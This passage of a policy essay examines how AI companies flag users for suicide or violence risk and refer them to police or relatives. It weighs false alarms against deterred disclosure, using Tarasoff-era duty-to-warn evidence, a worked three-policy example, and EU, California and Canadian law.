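None of these companies has published a false positive rate for its detector or for its reviewers. They could already measure part of it from the number of automated flags their staff dismiss. The reviewers' mistakes are harder to count, because someone has to find out what the parent, friend or police officer discovered. Meta has been prompting police visits since 2017 and could have asked the responders what they found, but it has not released any such answers.

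OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. The reports are to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure, such as the number of referrals by country or of closed accounts, and that OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful. The total number of referrals would be of little use without the number that turned out to be mistaken. Success stories alone would be even less useful, because any company with enough users will have some.

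Even complete figures on alerts would leave out people who write nothing because they fear being reported, and publicity about recent arrests gives ChatGPT and Claude users more reason to fear it. If OpenAI reports next year that fewer conversations contain signs of suicidal intent, fewer users may be suicidal, or more of them may be hiding it.

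## Design choices for AI systems that act on predictions about users

If a company's AI assistant flags users for a rare harm, most of them will be safe, as is true when a county or a hospital makes such predictions. The company's response to the flag will matter more to those users than the quality of the model. Unlike the models in Allegheny County and at VHA, which relied on old records, an assistant can ask a user within seconds whether a violent passage comes from a story.

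In other respects the assistant is worse placed than a caseworker, who can visit a home and talk to a teacher. The assistant has only the user's side of events, and the company may not know the user's real name or address. The company has no caseworker to send, so after giving a helpline number, its next step is usually to contact a relative or the police. With 1.2 billion users, even a tiny error rate produces many errors.

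The company also depends on people's willingness to confide, because users can stop telling an assistant things if they dislike how it uses them. Allegheny County doesn't have this problem with jail records, which stay in its database however it uses them.

### Early action and restraint

The case for acting early is that it may save lives. OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages eight months before the killings in Tumbler Ridge. If only one organization has a warning and doesn't share it, nobody else can act on it, including the possible victims. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it "looks like" OpenAI could have prevented the killings, according to The Canadian Press (2026). He wants a legal threshold for reporting, and told paNOW that it would also protect companies from privacy complaints.

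*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a mandatory reporting law, with experts screening messages before anyone calls the police. It concedes that such a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly credible and imminent. That is a large concession, because Tumbler Ridge is the main reason people are proposing these laws.

Some arguments for restraint are practical. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Michael Geist, an internet law professor, pointed out in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* favors voluntary standards that companies develop with police and health professionals.

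The more serious argument against referrals is that people will stop confiding. Suppose 1,000 people who would otherwise attempt suicide tell an assistant how they feel. If the assistant replies kindly and never refers anyone, it prevents 5 percent of the attempts, or 50. If it makes referrals, it prevents 10 percent of attempts among those who still confide. That is 100 attempts if everyone keeps confiding, 50 if half of them stop, and fewer than 50 if more than half stop. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many people would stop confiding.

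### When therapists had to warn

Therapists have faced this conflict for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he did. Her parents sued, and the Supreme Court of California first ruled that therapists must warn potential victims. It then reheard the case, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) it replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect, which a therapist could meet by giving a warning or in other ways. *Back to the Past in California* describes how people kept calling it a duty to warn, to the point that two appeal rulings in 2004 assumed it was one.

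According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, Poddar's clinicians tried to keep him in therapy, tried to have him committed and notified the police. Campus officers briefly detained him but let him go because he seemed rational. The clinicians did not warn Tarasoff herself. The case that created the duty is therefore also one in which a report to the police failed.

Other states followed California. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 states with statutes. These differ in whether they apply to imminent or serious danger, whether they need an identifiable victim or a specific threat, and whether they require the clinician to act or only permit a warning. Clinicians who gave a warning could also be liable for breaching confidentiality, as one psychiatrist was.

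*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) used this variation to test whether the laws save lives. The study in effect made a difference-in-differences comparison across many states and dates, and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicide. Edwards suggests that patients who know a therapist must report them may forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. An earlier version, in the dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, also looked separately at killings by people the victim knew, which a therapist's warning is most likely to concern.

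This is the most direct evidence that a reporting duty can backfire, but it is weak. American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the decades after Tarasoff for reasons unrelated to therapy. If killings were already rising faster in the states that adopted mandatory laws, the study's method would count that difference as an effect of the laws. Statisticians have also learned since 2014 that such comparisons can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effects build up gradually. Few killers are therapy patients, yet to raise a state's homicide rate by 2 percent, a law would have to cause one extra killing for every 50 that already occurred, by people whom treatment would otherwise have stopped. The study seems to have drawn no direct published reply, so these doubts remain unresolved.

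There is firmer evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they reveal them. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70 percent of those who had hidden such thoughts feared the practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9 percent of roughly 513 young people gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional, compared with 15.8 percent who said the thoughts were not interfering much with their lives. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* reports similar fears among men and young people in primary care.

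All of this evidence concerns suicide and comes from what people said about their own motives. Nobody has comparable data on people who are thinking about violence. The comparison with therapy is also limited, because a patient who leaves therapy loses a treatment, while a user who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose very little if the chatbot was not helping. The evidence therefore supports restraint most strongly when users are a danger only to themselves and the conversations are doing them some good.

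### Asking, telling and consent

Asking people before acting takes very little effort, and it would probably have cleared up many of the false alarms set off by students' homework in Lawrence, Kansas. But people may lie, or answer honestly and change their minds a week later. Most VHA patients who died by suicide had screened negative for suicidal thoughts, and someone planning an attack can claim to be doing research for a novel. The question also has to be clear. When a caseworker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed his baby, he apparently counted only the feeds he gave himself.

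A user's answer should therefore change the company's estimate of the risk but not determine it alone. A user who says a threat is fiction is more believable if they have spent weeks on the manuscript than if they have just asked when a particular woman leaves her gym.

Telling users about a flag before telling anyone else gives them a chance to correct a mistake or ask for help themselves. General rules are worth publishing too. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student hesitated to be honest with a new counselor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". Clear rules would reassure users who imagine something worse than the company would do, but would put off users who learn that it does call the police. The therapy clients wanted the threat itself reduced, and describing it more clearly might not have helped them.

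Telling users in advance that they will be reported is dangerous when somebody else is at risk, because they could hide evidence or attack sooner. A company could reasonably publish its rules and notify users before sending an alert about self-harm, but give no notice before reporting a threat to another person.

Consent in advance lets people decide while they are well whom to notify if they get worse. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works this way. The choice can become outdated, for instance after a divorce, so a company should ask users to confirm it from time to time. Accepting terms of service does not replace this consent, as the Crisis Text Line affair showed. OpenAI has published no results from Trusted Contact, so the argument for it rests on respect for users' choices and the hope that people will confide more when they control who finds out.

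### Matching the response to the danger

An AI system needs little evidence to show someone a helpline number but strong evidence to send police to their home, because the expected benefit has to outweigh the harm the intervention may do. The study of involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County supports this, since the patients who did worse when hospitalized were those whose cases doctors disagreed about. But a high threshold for calling the police will exclude some people who later kill, as OpenAI's threshold did in June 2025.

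A company could lessen that drawback by adding responses between closing an account and requesting a police visit. Staff could look at the account again a month later, or a clinician could offer to talk. These steps would let the company act on warnings of serious but not imminent danger, a distinction some of the duty-to-protect statutes already make. They would cost money, and a call from a technology company's clinician might not help anyone. It might even do harm. A trial found more self-harm among people offered online skills training, which had also seemed harmless.

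Danger to self and danger to others need different handling. When only the user is at risk, their wishes should carry great weight, and a friend or clinician is usually a better first contact than a police officer. If someone else is at risk, the decision to act cannot depend on the user's consent, and the possible victim needs to know. OpenAI refers these cases to the police, who then decide whether to warn anyone. In Tarasoff, the police knew of the threat but nobody warned the victim, so it would make sense for the company to ask the police whether they gave a warning.

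Some users belong in both categories. The former Goldman Sachs analyst planned to shoot his ex-girlfriend and then himself. A team that handled only suicide might have sent him a helpline number and left her unprotected. Any threat to another person should therefore go to the team that handles threats, whatever else the message contains.

### Retention, appeals and published results

Data used to protect people tend to be put to other uses, and the simplest defense is a short list of permitted uses that the company cannot extend without asking users again. For example, a suicide flag should not affect advertising, prices or hiring. Deletion dates limit the damage from leaks and outdated information, and the ACLU's audit in Allegheny suggests that they need not reduce accuracy much.

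If a company deletes everything quickly, though, its staff can't recognize a worsening pattern or a banned user who returns. According to CIGI, OpenAI also agreed after Tumbler Ridge to review past cases under its new criteria, which it could not do if it had deleted the records. One compromise is to delete dismissed flags within weeks and keep confirmed threats for a fixed period.

Users also need a way to contest a flag. An appeal can restore an account but cannot undo a police visit, so the company has to do most of its checking before it takes a coercive step. If the company later learns that an alert was wrong, it should tell everyone who received it. Otherwise the mistake stays in a police file, or a parent goes on believing it. Appeals take staff time. Dangerous users will also file them, so the company may sometimes have to withhold from them what it knows about a threat.

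Published figures should include mistakes and outcomes as well as the number of alerts. OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in a quarter, few enough for its staff to ask about each one. Missed cases are harder to count. About 1.8 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal intent each week, and a detector that catches 90 percent of them would miss about one in every 6,700 users overall. Reviewers who read the chats of 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would find about 15 missed cases, but they would intrude considerably on the privacy of the other 99,985.

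Randomized rollout would provide the best evidence. No company should ignore a credible threat for the sake of an experiment, but it could randomly choose which users get a question first and which get a helpline number immediately, or stagger a new feature by region as VHA did with its opioid reviews. ChatGPT has enough users for such a trial, since the number who show explicit signs in one week is over four times what the REACH VET researchers would have needed to detect a modest fall in suicides. Unlike VHA, however, OpenAI cannot look up who has died, so it would have to ask users for permission to check health or death records, or settle for weaker measures, such as whether they called the helpline.

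### One message under three policies

Suppose a user writes, "I want to be with her again. By Sunday I will be." The user could be a novelist drafting a widower's last letter, a grieving husband who visits his wife's grave on Sundays, or a man who intends to kill himself. Suppose also that of 1,000 people who send such a message, 600 are writing fiction, 380 are grieving or missing someone, and 20 intend suicide.

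Under the first policy, the company sends police to all of them. Under the second, the assistant stops the conversation and gives everyone a crisis line. Under the third, it mentions the crisis line, asks what the user means, and passes the conversation to a human reviewer only if the answer is worrying. Assume that 5 percent of the safe users give a worrying answer and that 12 of the 20 users at risk answer truthfully.

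| Policy | Safe users affected | People at risk missed | Share of responses that reach someone at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police visit | 980 visits | 0 | 2% |
| Interruption and crisis line | 980 interruptions | 0 | 2% |
| Question, then review | 49 reviews | 8 | 20% |

Under the first policy, a police officer comes to the novelist's door. Under the second, the chatbot interrupts a chapter to give the novelist a phone number, and under the third, it asks a question. The interruption does the novelist little harm, but the widower may feel that even the chatbot does not want to hear about his wife.

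The first policy misses nobody until users find out about it and some stop writing such things. If more than 8 of the 20 people at risk stopped, it would miss more of them than asking does. That comparison depends heavily on how many people answer honestly. In the VHA, 72 percent of suicides followed a negative screening. If the same share of those at risk denied being at risk, asking would miss about 14 of the 20. Those people would still have the crisis line number if the system gave it along with the question, which is a good reason to do so.

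The third policy looks best for this message, because a 2 percent chance of being right is far too low to justify police visits and the question spares nearly all the safe users. But if the user had instead written "By Sunday we'll both be gone," a second person might be in danger, and the company should have staff read the conversation at once, whatever the user answers.

### What the law requires

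European law's limits apply mostly to automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law, and explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. A referral that a human reviewer approves may fall outside the article. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself be the decision if someone else relies heavily on it, so having a reviewer who approves nearly every flag may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

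Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A detector that picks out written threats is probably lawful, but a score that marks someone as a likely attacker because of their moods and habits might not be. Since August 2, 2026, the act has also required companies to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life to tell the authorities promptly, but it is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

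California regulates companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, direct users to crisis helplines and publish their protocols. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires them to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027, and allows people injured by a violation to sue. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals but not how many were mistaken or whether they helped, so an operator whose chatbot referred every user to a helpline could look especially conscientious.

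Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), introduced in June 2026, goes further. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm anyone, the chatbot would have to "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. This is close to the second policy above. A company could still ask about a message whose meaning is unclear, but if it guessed wrong, it could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The bill also requires the same response to users who threaten others as to suicidal users, although directing someone to a crisis line does not warn the potential victim.

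The bill does not require companies to call the police. They would have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to call, and how many times they have called, according to the text from the Parliament of Canada. This is closer to what *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) had recommended than to Eby's threshold. Luke Neilson, of a civil liberties group that opposes the bill, predicts in the Epoch Times that companies will send doubtful cases to the police to be safe. The penalties are for failing to interrupt dangerous conversations, so the pressure to call the police is less direct than he suggests. He is right that a company cannot interrupt those conversations without scanning harmless ones, though the large companies already scan them.

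The bill addresses missed cases much more thoroughly than false alarms. Chatbot users would get a tool to report that the company failed to respond to a crisis, but to report that it overreacted, they could only complain to a staff member or the regulator. Approved researchers could ask for company data, but not for the circumstances of police referrals, which they would need to judge whether the referrals were justified. The bill's rules on deleting preserved content after a year and on asking for a decision to be reconsidered cover social media but not chatbots.

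In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill. By December 5, the committee studying C-34 had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). DLA Piper expects that even if the bill passes quickly, it could take years to come fully into force.
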